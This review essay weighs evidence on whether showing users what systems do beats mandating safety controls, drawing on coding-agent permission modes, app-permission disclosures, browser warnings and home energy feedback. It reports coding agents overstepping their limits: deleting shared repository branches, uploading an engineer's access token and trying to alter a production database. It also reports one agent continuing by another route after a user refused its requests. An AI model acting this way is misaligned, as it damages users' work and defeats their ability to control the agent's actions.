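# Visibility and mandates in the adoption of safety controls by users

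## The claim that visibility works better than mandates

A safety control is any setting, tool or step that limits the harm a computer system can do. Software makers make many of these controls optional, and many users leave them off. Das, Faklaris and colleagues (2022), in *The Security & Privacy Acceptance Framework (SPAF)*, note that in early 2018 fewer than 10% of Google account holders had enrolled in two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. One proposed remedy is to show people what a system does, on the view that they will then adopt controls they would not use if ordered to. The claim has become more important with AI coding agents, because many of the people who run them have no employer or administrator who could mandate controls.

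A developer who works alone might run a coding agent on her laptop. The agent is an AI system that writes code, runs commands, edits files and uses tools on her machine, so a mistake can do real damage. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, lists examples from an internal log of misbehaviour by the company's own agents. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Others uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter a live production database. No attacker was involved. Anthropic attributes the incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative the user had not intended.

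The developer can limit such accidents in several ways, as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, illustrates. A permission prompt is a request for approval of one action. In Claude Code's manual mode, prompts appear before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, though users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An allow-rule is a standing instruction that lets a class of actions run without a prompt. Anthropic explains that the program, not the model, enforces these rules, so telling the agent to be careful changes what it attempts but not its permissions.

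A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. Anthropic describes it as safe but laborious, since each new capability needs configuring. In automated review, a second model handles approvals by checking the agent's actions and blocking those it classifies as dangerous. As Anthropic first built it, this reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. In bypass mode, the agent acts without permission prompts. Anthropic's *Permission modes* recommends this mode only inside isolated environments. The first time a developer enables it, a dialogue asks her to accept responsibility for what follows. Once she accepts, the dialogue no longer appears in later sessions.

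### Showing, requiring and presetting

Visibility here means showing users what a system has done, is doing or is about to do. It takes four forms. Disclosure is information given to users afterwards about what a system did, such as how often an app read their location. A warning is a message, such as the bypass dialogue, shown at the moment of choice that the next step may be dangerous. Feedback is repeated or continuous information about the results of the user's own behaviour, such as a running count of the electricity a household has used. A dashboard is a collected record of a system's activity that someone must open to see.

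These forms differ in how noticeable they are. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* places security messages on a scale from active, where the user cannot continue without responding, to passive, where an icon changes colour and nothing else happens. It also includes training and written policies among its message types, but these fall outside visibility as defined here because they teach people what to do and need not reveal what the system is doing.

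The claim that visibility works better than mandates concerns what the user sees, and it descends from research on usable security. *Two Experiences Designing for Effective Security* (De Paula, Ding and colleagues, 2005) describes software that displayed a system's configuration and activity so that people could make informed decisions about privacy and security, which is a more modest goal than outperforming a mandate. In AI governance, *Visibility into AI Agents* uses the word differently, for information that regulators and other overseers need about where, why, how and by whom certain agents are used.

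A mandate is a rule that makes a control a condition of using a service, holding a job or obeying the law. A default is the setting that applies unless the user changes it. Defaults are neither mandates nor a form of visibility, although writers on the subject sometimes classify them as one or the other. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic made automated review the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. This is not a mandate, because a developer can return to manual approval with a keystroke. It doesn't depend on visibility either, because it applies even to a developer who ignores the program's notice about the change and learns nothing about the agent.

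The claim also depends on what a study counts as success. A developer might obey a warning once by refusing a single deletion, adopt a control by turning it on and keeping it on, or suffer less harm because her files and credentials stay safe. Researchers often treat evidence of one outcome as evidence of another, but any one can easily occur without the others. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a practitioner who refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent then stopped asking and continued by another route, and he could not tell whether that route respected his refusals. A developer who keeps the sandbox on can still lose files, since Anthropic says a command inside it can delete her working directory. Harm can also fall without any decision by the developer, as when automated review blocks a command while she is away from her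 desk.

### The argument and what would count against it

Spelled out, the case for visibility has five premises:

1. Users do not know what the system does.
2. Showing them corrects this.
3. The corrected belief leads to safer choices.
4. The change lasts.
5. Mandates cannot do the same job for people whom nobody commands.

The conclusion is that anyone who wants such people to adopt safety controls should show them what their systems do. Premises 2 to 4 describe successive steps, so losses compound. If each step worked for 80% of the people who reached it, only about half would end up with a lasting change. In Cranor's similar framework, the user must notice a message, keep paying attention to it, understand it, learn from it what to do, and be willing and able to act. She offers the framework as a checklist for finding where a failure occurred and cautions that people may skip or repeat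 steps.

Users' ignorance (premise 1) is hard to establish because surveys mostly record how much people think they know. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the survey respondents, 73% said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, while 62.6% doubted that agents do what they claim to be doing. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. High confidence does not refute the premise, since a confident user may be wrong. A direct test would be to ask users what the agent did in a session and compare their answers with the log. If the answers matched without any added display, that would undermine the premise.

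The second premise fails if people overlook or misread the display. Cranor cites studies in which some users had never seen the padlock icon that marks an encrypted connection in their browser, and an eye-tracking experiment in which most participants did not look for it. With agents, the problem may be that there is too much to read. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of respondents wanted a persistent record or audit log, but 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of the agent's displayed reasoning because they lack time, are tired or find there is too much of it. Wanting a record is therefore weak evidence that a user would read it.

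Premise 3 holds that a user who learns something true from the display will act on it, but one finding already counts against this. Fang, Goette and colleagues (2020) ran a three-month randomised field experiment on saving energy in one everyday activity. Home energy reports made people better informed but did not reduce their energy use. Real-time feedback did reduce it, and adding the reports to the feedback raised the savings by more than half. This weakens the assumption that knowledge is what changes behaviour, but not the case for visibility as such, because the real-time display was also a form of visibility.

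Das and colleagues sort the obstacles to recommended security behaviour into awareness, motivation and ability. People may not know of a threat or its remedy, may know of the remedy but find it too much trouble, or may want to act but not know how. Visibility mainly addresses awareness. A developer who has just learned that her agent read a credentials file may still find the sandbox too tedious to configure. According to Das and colleagues' literature review, measures that address all three barriers together are likely to do better than measures aimed at one.

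The main threat to lasting change (premise 4) is habituation, the decline in attention to a message as it is repeated. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of the respondents who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful about requests over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. An effect that shrinks with each exposure, or disappears when the display is removed, would be evidence against the premise. How much habituation matters depends on the control. Reading prompts attentively takes effort every time, whereas a developer who has configured a sandbox mostly just has to leave it alone. A short-lived scare could therefore be enough to get developers to use a sandbox, but not to keep them reading prompts carefully.

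The last premise is the most open to challenge, although it looks the safest. In a company, an administrator can remove bypass mode from every employee's copy of Claude Code. An individual developer who chooses and configures her own agent has no administrator, but its vendor can still set conditions of use. Anthropic's documentation describes several. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start in bypass mode with full administrative privileges unless it detects a sandbox. In every mode, it either asks for approval or blocks the command when it recognises an attempt to delete the home directory or the root of the file system. These are mandates by the definition above, and they apply even to developers who have no employer. But in recent versions, a developer in bypass mode can switch off the deletion prompt by setting a variable before launch. The premise would fail if vendors or online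 services imposed a control on unaffiliated users and most of them kept it, without switching to a rival or finding a workaround.

There is some evidence of what users do when safety controls are neither mandated nor made very visible. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers who use AI coding assistants, found that some participants without formal guidance restricted their agents' permissions, wrote configuration files to constrain them or reviewed changes one at a time. Less experienced participants mostly did none of this. Voluntary adoption was thus lower among the users who arguably need controls most, though the finding does not show whether mandates or greater visibility would raise it.

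### A strong version and a weak one

The strong version of the claim that visibility works better than mandates holds that mandates do not produce adoption. One well-measured case in which a requirement was followed by high and lasting use of a control would refute it as a general claim. Adoption, as defined here, means that the control is on and stays on, so a user who resents the control but keeps it on has adopted it. Defenders of the strong version might reply that people comply with mandates without conviction, but that would be a different claim, about willing adoption.

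The weak version of the claim is that visibility is the best way to increase adoption where mandates cannot reach, which excludes workplaces and areas governed by law. This may well be true of some groups and some controls, but it does not follow from the five premises. Even if all five are true, a default might do better, since it also reaches people who are under no mandate and requires less effort from them. Cranor advises designers to keep humans out of security-critical tasks where they can, and suggests that well-chosen defaults may leave most people more secure than their own choices would. Evidence for the weak version therefore has to compare visibility with defaults and automation, as well as with no display.

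### Why volunteers can mislead

Much of the evidence on feedback comes from people who signed up to receive it. They tend to be more interested in the subject than their neighbours, and are probably readier to act on what they see. If researchers randomly give half of these volunteers a display, they can compare the two halves fairly, but they still measure the effect only on volunteers.

*Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which the electricity utility in Sacramento, California, invited some households to join a plan with higher prices at peak hours and placed others on the plan unless they opted out. About 20% of the invited households joined, while over 90% of those placed on the plan stayed. Households that would not have joined but did not leave made up more than 70% of the sample, and they cut their peak consumption by about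 half as much as those that actively joined.

If the average reduction among active joiners is set at 100, the rounded figures give an average of about 61 across everyone who stayed on the plan by default. A trial confined to joiners would therefore overstate the effect on that wider group by more than 60%. Yet the default produced a larger overall reduction, averaging about 55 per household that received the offer, compared with about 20 for the invitation. The Sacramento treatment was a price schedule, not a display, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not measure the bias in any feedback study. Volunteers can also bias a result downwards if they had already made the easy savings before the study began.

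Self-selection also weakens research on coding agents. Salerno and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through professional contacts, online forums and social media, and they acknowledge that their sample may contain more people with strong experiences or opinions about permissions. Self-selection can also occur after recruitment, because a dashboard reaches only those who open it. Comparing developers who open it with those who do not would attribute to the dashboard caution that its readers already had. A sounder test would assign the dashboard at random and count everyone who received it, including those who never opened it.

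## Privacy disclosures and security warnings

Researchers first tested the case for visibility on phones and web browsers, whose makers have long tried to tell people what software does with their data and which websites are dangerous. This research bears on the first three premises, which are that users lack this information, that showing it to them corrects the problem, and that they then make safer choices. One small field study touched on all three by telling people how often the apps on their own phones read their data.

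### Telling people how often apps read their data

For *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (2015), Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues followed 23 Android users for 22 days between May and July 2014. During the first week, software on the phones only recorded what the apps did. In the second week, participants gained access to AppOps, a permission manager that Google had included in Android but hidden, which let them deny a single permission, such as location, to a single app. For the last eight days, they also received a daily message about one type of data. The message gave the number of apps that had read the data, the total number of times they had read it, and the names of three of the apps. From the message, participants could open AppOps, see a full list of apps and counts, or choose to keep sharing.

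The interviews supported the first premise. All eight interviewed participants said the counts had caught their attention. One, whose count was 4,182, said it felt like "being followed by my own phone" and later removed a weather app that had been reading his location. His surprise suggests that he had expected a much lower number, which is better evidence of ignorance than a survey of how much people think they know.

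The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. With the manager alone, 15 participants restricted 272 permissions. Once the messages began, 16 participants restricted another 122. The researchers attributed 95 of these to a message because the participant had opened AppOps from it and made the change within ten minutes. By this measure, 17 of the 125 messages (13.6%) led directly to restrictions, with an average of five or six each.

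Much of the effect came from simply having the control. Participants made 69% of their restrictions before any message arrived, and only 24% in direct response to one. This comparison somewhat understates the messages' effect, because people who had already restricted the apps that bothered them had less left to do. It also puts the manager's second week at a disadvantage, because the novelty had gone. The best evidence for disclosure is that five participants restricted nothing while they had only the manager, then restricted apps after the messages started.

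The study had no control group. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so nobody used AppOps for a second week without messages. Interest in AppOps was already fading. On the tenth day of the study, 39% of participants opened it, and on the fourteenth, 4% did. If that decline had continued, participants would have made few further restrictions, so the messages probably led to some. But participants also made 27 restrictions in the last phase that the researchers did not trace to a message, and the messages may only have hastened some of the other 95.

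Participants responded less often to repeated messages. Each type of data came up twice, four days apart, and participants opened AppOps after 23 of the 41 first messages but only 11 of the 41 second ones. The drop may reflect habituation, or, as Almuhimedi and colleagues suggest, people's preferences may simply not have changed in four days. Smaller counts could also explain it. The first message about each type covered two weeks or more and the second only four days, so the second usually reported a smaller number, and participants were more likely to open AppOps when the counts were high. The study cannot separate the effect of habituation from that of smaller counts.

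Besides informing participants, the messages highlighted the button for changing settings, worded the alternative as a choice to "keep sharing" data, and opened AppOps directly so that participants didn't have to find it. Of the restrictions that followed messages, 68% concerned types of data other than the one in the message, possibly because AppOps lists all of an app's permissions on one screen. The layout of the control may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of disclosure.

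Putting the information next to the control seems to matter a good deal. Almuhimedi and colleagues cite an experiment by Adjerid and others in which a 15-second delay between a simple privacy notice and the related choice was enough to undo the notice's effect. Bad timing can also make messages ineffective. One participant always received hers at work and never had time for them, and another dismissed his first in confusion because it covered his running app in the middle of a run.

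A restricted permission stays restricted without further attention, so these participants had fully adopted a control, at least for the length of the study. They could not necessarily keep it, because Google made AppOps inaccessible in Android 4.4.2. Participants had to promise not to install that update, and the researchers disqualified three who installed it.

### How people respond to browser warnings

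The three main kinds of browser warning are malware, phishing and certificate warnings. The first two appear when a site is on a list of pages known to spread malicious software or steal passwords, and they are rarely wrong. Certificate warnings appear when the browser cannot verify a site's identity from its certificate, the digital credential that a secure site presents. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but more often the site is misconfigured.

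Early laboratory studies gave the impression that hardly anyone takes such warnings seriously. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, checked this against ordinary browsing, using over 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown to users who shared usage statistics. They measured how often users clicked through, meaning that they dismissed the warning and went on to the site:

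| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users thus heeded five of the six warnings. Akhawe and Felt attribute the contrast with earlier work partly to redesigned warnings and partly to the artificial setting of a laboratory. In one experiment they review, 53% of participants clicked through a warning on a banking site, but 36% of those using their own accounts did so. In another, over 40% of participants said that the laboratory had influenced them, for example because they felt safe there.

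The 37-point gap between the two browsers' click-through rates for certificate warnings is harder to interpret. Chrome refused to load certain important sites when their certificates failed, so its users never had the chance to heed a warning there. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 points. Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose someone leaves one suspicious site after seeing a warning, but trusts another and visits it nine times. In Firefox she sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome she sees ten and clicks through nine, a rate of 90%, although she behaves the same way in both.

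To isolate the effect of design, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, showed randomly chosen Chrome users a copy of the Firefox warning. The share who clicked through fell from 67.9% to 56.1%. After allowing for a further confirmation box that the copy lacked, the researchers estimate that design accounts for a third to a half of the gap between the two browsers. Several popular design ideas had little effect. Pictures of a policeman or a criminal staring at the user made little or no difference, and requiring a second step stopped few people, as 98% of those who took the first step past the copied warning also took the second.

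Users did respond to differences in what the warnings said. In Chrome, whose warnings described the specific fault, they clicked through 81.8% of warnings about certificates from an unrecognised issuer, but only 57.4% of those about expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign that at least some people pay attention. An expired certificate may also surprise users more, because it tends to appear on a site that used to work.

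Yet a user can notice a warning and still not believe it. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) examined nearly 3.9 million malware warnings in Chrome. Users ignored 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before, compared with 13.1% of those about new sites. In an accompanying survey experiment, participants reasoned that the warning was probably a mistake because a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware. They did not seem to realise that attackers can compromise reputable sites. A more noticeable warning would not fix this failure of premise 2, because these users had received the information but trusted their existing beliefs more.

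### Safer choices without understanding

The most direct evidence on premise 3 comes from a redesign of Chrome's certificate warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) tried to make people understand the warning or, failing that, heed it. They replaced technical terms with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit card details. They also used "opinionated design", which steers people visually towards the recommended choice. They made the button for returning to safety bright blue and put the link for proceeding in plain grey text behind a button labelled "Advanced".

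To test understanding, the researchers collected 7,537 answers to one-question surveys, which readers of news and other sites filled in to get past a paywall. One question asked whether ignoring the warning might let a hacker read your email, which was the correct answer, or give your computer malware. The share who answered correctly rose from 37.7% with the old Chrome text to 49.2% with the new text, which is still no better than guessing. On a question about which data were at risk, large majorities chose "all of the above" whichever text they saw. People showed some understanding with every text, judging an attack more likely to succeed when they were paying bills than when they were watching films, but the new wording did not improve this.

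Behaviour changed much more. In a randomised experiment on pre-release versions of Chrome, users heeded 30.9% of the old warnings. New text raised this to 32.1% in the old layout and 58.3% in the new one. After Google released the redesign to everyone, the share heeded by users who shared statistics rose from 37% to 62%.

Steering thus led users to safer choices without correcting their beliefs. The experiment also offers some evidence that understanding can improve with little change in behavior, because the new text raised one kind of understanding by over 11 points and adherence by about one. This evidence is weaker because the survey and the experiment drew on different people and, even with the new text, understanding was too poor to have guided almost anyone. The new text also made the button for proceeding slightly larger in the old layout, which might have offset some of the benefit.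 Because nobody had yet written a warning that users understood well, the results do not show that such a warning would fail.

The finding fits poorly with the argument that visibility changes users' behavior by giving them new knowledge. Both layouts gave much the same information, and the difference came from making one option prominent and the other harder to find. The warning could still be called a form of visibility, and it worked, but in this respect the redesign resembles a default more than a disclosure.

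Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019) describes a later Firefox redesign with the same two aims of comprehension and adherence. Besides safety, the redesign was meant to keep users who see these errors from switching to another browser. Felt and colleagues shared this concern, because people who miss the hidden link may think they cannot proceed and switch browsers. They could not measure how many did, but they found no complaints about it in Chrome's help centre.

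### How quickly people stop noticing

Habituation threatens premise 2 as well as lasting change, because people cannot learn from a message they no longer take in. The usual explanation is that the brain forms a model of something the first time a person sees it, compares later sightings with that model, and suppresses its response when they match. This happens without the person deciding to ignore the message.

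Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, observed habituation in 15 people, whom they scanned on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Each day, participants saw 20 warnings four times each in unchanged form and another 20 four times each with variations, such as a red background or a jiggling animation. The researchers used new images of ordinary software as a baseline to distinguish habituation from tiredness. As warnings recurred, activity in visual areas of the brain fell and participants fixed their eyes on fewer points. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline over the week. Varying the warnings' appearance slowed the decline.

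Viewing 260 images a day in a scanner is very different from ordinary computer use, so the researchers also ran a three-week field experiment. They told 102 students which four app permissions were dangerous, such as permission to delete photos, and quizzed them to make sure they knew. Each weekday, the students installed and ranked apps on their own phones from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. They saw an average of between four and five permission warnings a day, about a third of which listed a dangerous permission. One group always saw the same warning design, while the other saw changing designs. Both groups rejected 87% of the dangerous apps at the start. After three weeks, the first group rejected 55% and the second rejected 76%.

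The students knew from the outset what the warnings meant, so ignorance does not explain the decline. They may have paid less attention over time, or they may have reasonably inferred that the warnings didn't matter because nothing bad happened when they installed a dangerous app. Both groups could have made that inference, so the 21-point difference between them at the end must come from the changing appearance of the warnings, which suggests a loss of attention. The 11-point fall among students who saw changing designs could have either cause.

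Habituation may also spread from one kind of message to another. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues argue that people used to everyday notifications may respond less to security warnings that look similar, even the first time they see them. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings*, a 2023 review of the field, likewise warns of what it calls contamination between systems. If this is right, users can respond less to a vendor's warnings because of habits they formed with other vendors' messages, even if that vendor shows few warnings itself.

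Other evidence suggests that habituation matters less than is often assumed. Adherence to Chrome's redesigned certificate warning was 62% just after its release and 61% several months later. Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018), in *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, surveyed over 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings. Users had many reasons for heeding or ignoring the warnings, which depended on context, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. Habituation is largely unconscious, so people may not report it when asked for their reasons, but the stable adherence in Chrome was not measured by self-report.

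Warning frequency probably explains much of the disagreement. The students saw several warnings a day, whereas Felt and colleagues report that most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month. A coding agent's permission prompts are probably closer to the students' case. Habituation studies therefore do not show that all warnings lose their effect, nor do the Chrome results show that frequent warnings remain effective.

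Browsers can try to reduce the false alarm effect, in which each unfounded warning makes people less inclined to heed the next, by showing warnings less often. With this aim, Weinberger and Felt (2016), in *A Week to Remember*, varied how long Chrome remembered a user's decision to proceed past a certificate warning. Adherence ranged from 56% to 70% depending on the policy. Some of this difference may come from who is counted, however. If the browser stops asking people who always click through, they drop out of the count and the adherence rate rises even when nobody has become more careful.

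### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that users who reject security advice are often behaving rationally, because following it takes more time and effort than the harm it prevents would justify. Habituation research, by contrast, treats a dismissed warning as a failure of attention. Herley calculated that if every user spent even a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, the time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all losses from phishing. People who write security advice tend not to count this time because it isn't their own.

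The argument can be put as a simple comparison. Reading a prompt carefully is worthwhile if

chance of danger × chance of catching it × harm > reading time.

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, that a careful reader would catch half of the dangerous ones, and that the damage from each one missed takes ten hours to repair. Reading a prompt carefully would then save an expected 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 10 hours, or 18 seconds. A user who needs longer than that to read it would save time, on average, by approving it unread.

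The result is sensitive to every term. If only one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, reading is worth less than two seconds. If the harm is 1,000 hours, for example because the user loses work she cannot recover, reading is worth half an hour. Filtering out nine in ten of the harmless prompts, while keeping all the dangerous ones, raises the chance of danger to about one in 100 and the worthwhile reading time to about three minutes. If users cannot understand a prompt, the chance of catching the danger is close to zero, so reading it wastes time at almost any level of risk. Comprehension therefore matters even though Felt and colleagues raised adherence without it.

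Browser users' behavior roughly fits this picture. Malware and phishing warnings are nearly always right, and users click through them less often than through certificate warnings, which are mostly false alarms. Akhawe and Felt also found that people dismissed the most common type of certificate error fastest, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. They interpret this as a sign of warning fatigue, but someone who had correctly learned that this error is usually harmless, and so sensibly stopped reading the warning, would behave the same way.

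Herley wrote that all certificate errors seemed to be false positives, which was too strong, at least for later years. Felt and colleagues mention Syrian users who saw such warnings during an apparent attack on Facebook connections, and Chinese users who saw them during attacks on Google and GitHub. A dissident who ignores such a warning risks enormous harm. Averaging the harm over all users hides the risk to these people, who most need the warnings to work.

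The comparison also assumes that the user knows the odds of harm, but someone who has never encountered a real attack may put them at zero. The people who trusted familiar sites over malware warnings predictably underestimated the danger. The harm may also fall on others, for example when a developer's leaked credentials expose her customers' data. Ignoring the prompt can then be reasonable for her but bad overall.

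The same reasoning raises a doubt about adherence as a measure of success. Steering people away from a site takes none of their reading time, but they lose the use of the site. If one warning in 1,000 is for a real danger, and ignoring that warning causes ten hours of harm, always obeying saves an average of 36 seconds per warning. A user who loses a minute each time she goes without a harmless site is then worse off obeying. The rise in adherence from 37% to 62% therefore made people safer but not necessarily better off, and Felt and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which warnings were due to real attacks.

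The balance is different for controls that people set once, such as a sandbox. If a sandbox prevented half of the dangers in the example above, it would save five hours over 1,000 actions, which would justify several hours of configuration as long as it did not slow the user down much afterwards. Disclosure that prompts one lasting change can therefore be worthwhile even when reading every warning is not. This is a reason to judge the messages about app permissions by the lasting restrictions they led people to set, rather than by the large share that people dismissed.

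### Whether disclosure is worth requiring

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make a more general case against disclosure laws. These laws require companies, doctors and lenders to give people information before a decision, but leave the recipients free to choose. For this to work, lawmakers must pick the right information, disclosers must present it properly, and recipients must read it, understand it and use it well. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure regularly fails at each of these points.

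Ben-Shahar and Schneider also identify a problem of volume that better writing cannot solve. People receive so many disclosures that they would not have time to read them all, even if each were worth reading by itself. Studies of a single warning or notice miss this problem because they measure the attention it gains but not the attention other messages lose. Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude that lawmakers should stop relying on disclosure, which is cheap and uncontroversial enough to crowd out rules that might do more.

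Their criticism applies most clearly to long documents that people receive before an unfamiliar decision. The daily messages about app permissions were short and personal, and they led straight to a control. Still, participants, who were paid to take part, ignored a third of the messages and dismissed another quarter by choosing to keep sharing.

The main reply is that disclosure can change what vendors do even if ordinary users ignore it. Once a practice is public, a few attentive customers, journalists or competitors may be enough to put pressure on the vendor. Browser makers have relied on a similar effect. Felt and colleagues wanted fewer Chrome users to click through certificate warnings, partly in the hope that website developers would then obtain valid certificates. A false alarm that drives visitors away inconveniences them, but it gives the site's owner a reason to fix the fault.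 Their 2014 experiment did not measure whether owners responded. Browser makers have since turned to making secure connections the default.

Vendors can also respond to a notice requirement in ways that defeat its purpose. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of how adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities handle security and privacy notifications, reviews evidence that websites often use deceptive wording and visual cues in cookie banners to push people towards permissive settings. Chrome's redesigned warning also steered users, but towards the safer choice. Deceptive banners may well result when a law requires a notice but leaves its design to a company with an interest in what users choose.

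Phone makers have made disclosure a standard feature. Since late 2020, Apple has required apps in its store to have privacy labels, which summarise the data each app collects, as reported by its developer. Android has included a privacy dashboard since 2021, which shows which apps recently used the location, camera or microphone. The dashboard shows similar information to the messages of 2014, but people have to open it. The rapid loss of interest in AppOps suggests that few will keep doing so without a prompt.

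Research on the labels gives little support to premise 2. Zhang, Feng and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022) and found that the structure and terms confused them. The labels also weren't connected to the settings people could have used to act on what they read, a connection the permission study had provided.

There is also little evidence here that privacy labels led app vendors to track people less. In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after Apple introduced the labels and a rule that apps must ask before tracking people. The average number of tracking libraries, the ready-made components that collect data for advertisers and others, stayed roughly the same, and some labels were inaccurate. But where Apple's software withheld the phone's advertising identifier,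 apps could no longer collect it, although some turned to other ways of recognising the device.

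## Energy displays in the home

Household electricity allows a cleaner test of visibility than app permissions or browser warnings do. People cannot see how much electricity they are using, and most find out only weeks later, from a bill that gives one total for the whole house. Researchers can give displays to randomly chosen households and measure the effect from meter readings instead of self-reports. Because the displays provide feedback, these trials mainly test whether information changes behavior (premise 3) and whether the change lasts (premise 4).

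### A display combined with a price rise

In *Knowledge is (Less) Power*, Jessoe and Rapson (2013) studied 437 households in Connecticut during the summer of 2011. All had volunteered in response to an email from their electricity company, and they were wealthier than its average customer. The researchers randomly assigned 207 to a control group. Another 130 faced six temporary price rises, each lasting two or four hours. The remaining 100 faced the same price rises and also received an in-home display, a portable device that shows current electricity use, the price and the bill so far.

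For three of the price rises, households learned a day ahead that electricity would cost an extra $0.50 per kilowatt-hour, roughly 250% more than usual. For the other three, they had 30 minutes' notice of an extra $1.25. The researchers gave each household a separate account with $100 in it, deducted these charges from it, and let the household keep what was left. Using less therefore earned households money, but the price rises could not increase their ordinary bills.

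Households that faced only the price rises cut their use during those hours by 0 to 7%, depending on how much notice they had, while those with a display cut it by 8 to 22%. The 22% is an estimate for households that had the display installed. Twenty-eight of the 100 did not complete the study, which the researchers attribute to difficulty arranging an installer's visit. With all 100 counted, the reduction after a day's notice was 17%, compared with 7% for the price rise alone. The 17% is a better guide to the effect of offering a display, because people who can wait at home for an installer may also find it easier to switch things off during the day. Across all six events, the gap between the two groups was about ten percentage points. If the display had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance in about one trial in 23.

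The results suggest that the display did more than remind people that the price had gone up. Both groups were sent alerts by phone, email or text, and the electricity company recorded which households received them. If the display had worked mainly as a reminder, it should have helped most where the alert had not got through. But the clear difference was among households that had received the alert, where those with a display cut their use by about 16% and those without by about 5%. Among the others, the two groups did not differ significantly.

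Jessoe and Rapson think the display helped because people had learned from it which appliances use the most electricity. Households had owned the display for two to four months before the first price rise, long enough to switch on the air conditioner and see the reading rise. Those who said they had looked at it more than five times a week in the first month responded strongly to the price rises, while those who had looked one to five times a week hardly responded. This is weak evidence of learning, since people who are keen to save may also look more often. The few households that said they never looked at the display also made large reductions.

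Because no group received a display without the price rises, the experiment shows that the display made people respond more to a price, but not that a display would motivate anyone by itself. A trial in California gives some reason to doubt that it would. Kelly and Knottenbelt (2016), in *Does disaggregated electricity feedback reduce domestic electricity consumption?*, report that 1,685 customers of the utility PG&E received either an in-home display or access to a website for three months, with no significant saving overall. Customers whose price varied with the time of day saved 7.7%, but Kelly and Knottenbelt regard them as energy enthusiasts, so their interest in energy may explain the saving better than the price does.

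Even with a strong motive and good information, people may not act if they don't have time. In Connecticut, households responded more to a price rise with a day's notice than to one more than twice as large with half an hour's notice. In terms of the three barriers that Das and colleagues describe, the price gave households motivation and the display gave them awareness, but short notice limited their ability to respond.

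### Feedback during a shower

Tiefenbeck, Goette and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Salience Bias*, tested feedback on a single activity, showering. They gave 697 Swiss households a small meter that fits between the shower hose and the showerhead. For the first ten showers, it displayed only the water temperature. It then showed two of the three groups how much water and energy they had used so far in that shower, with an efficiency grade from A to G and a polar bear on an ice floe that shrank as energy use rose. The control group still saw only the temperature.

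Energy use fell as soon as the feedback appeared, by about 0.59 kilowatt-hours per shower, or 22%. The fifth of participants who had used the most energy at the outset also saved the most, at 1.47 kilowatt-hours per shower. Tiefenbeck and colleagues suggest that much of this saving came from use that people had not noticed and did not particularly value. One of the two feedback groups also saw how much water the previous shower had used. In a two-person household, this could reveal one person's consumption to the other, but it did not increase the savings.

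The feedback also made participants better at estimating how much water they used, while the control group did not improve. This supports premise 2, since the display corrected their beliefs. But better knowledge was probably not the main reason they used less, because the full effect appeared at the first shower with feedback. Fang, Goette and colleagues (2023) reach a similar view in *Complementarities in Behavioral Interventions*, a later version of the study of energy reports discussed at the start. In their experiment, which also concerned showering, they designed the reports mainly to improve knowledge of environmental impacts and the real-time feedback mainly to draw attention to consumption. The reports had no significant effect by themselves.

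Feedback on one activity saved more energy than feedback on the whole home. The participants in the study by Tiefenbeck and colleagues had earlier taken part in a trial of smart electricity meters, which saved an average of 0.2 kilowatt-hours per household per day, or 1% of household energy use. The shower meter saved 1.2 kilowatt-hours, or 5%. These percentages allow a fairer comparison than the 22%, which is a share of the energy used for showering alone. Unlike the earlier feedback, the shower meter's feedback concerned one action, appeared while people were performing it and was directly in front of them, and the comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

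The shower households had volunteered, and some could save money by using less hot water. Several of the same researchers then fitted the meters in 265 rooms at six Swiss hotels. They did not tell guests about the study, and guests paid nothing extra for using more energy. In 60% of the rooms, chosen at random, the meter gave full feedback, and in the others it showed only the temperature. Over 19,596 showers, guests who saw the full feedback used 11.4% less energy than the other guests.

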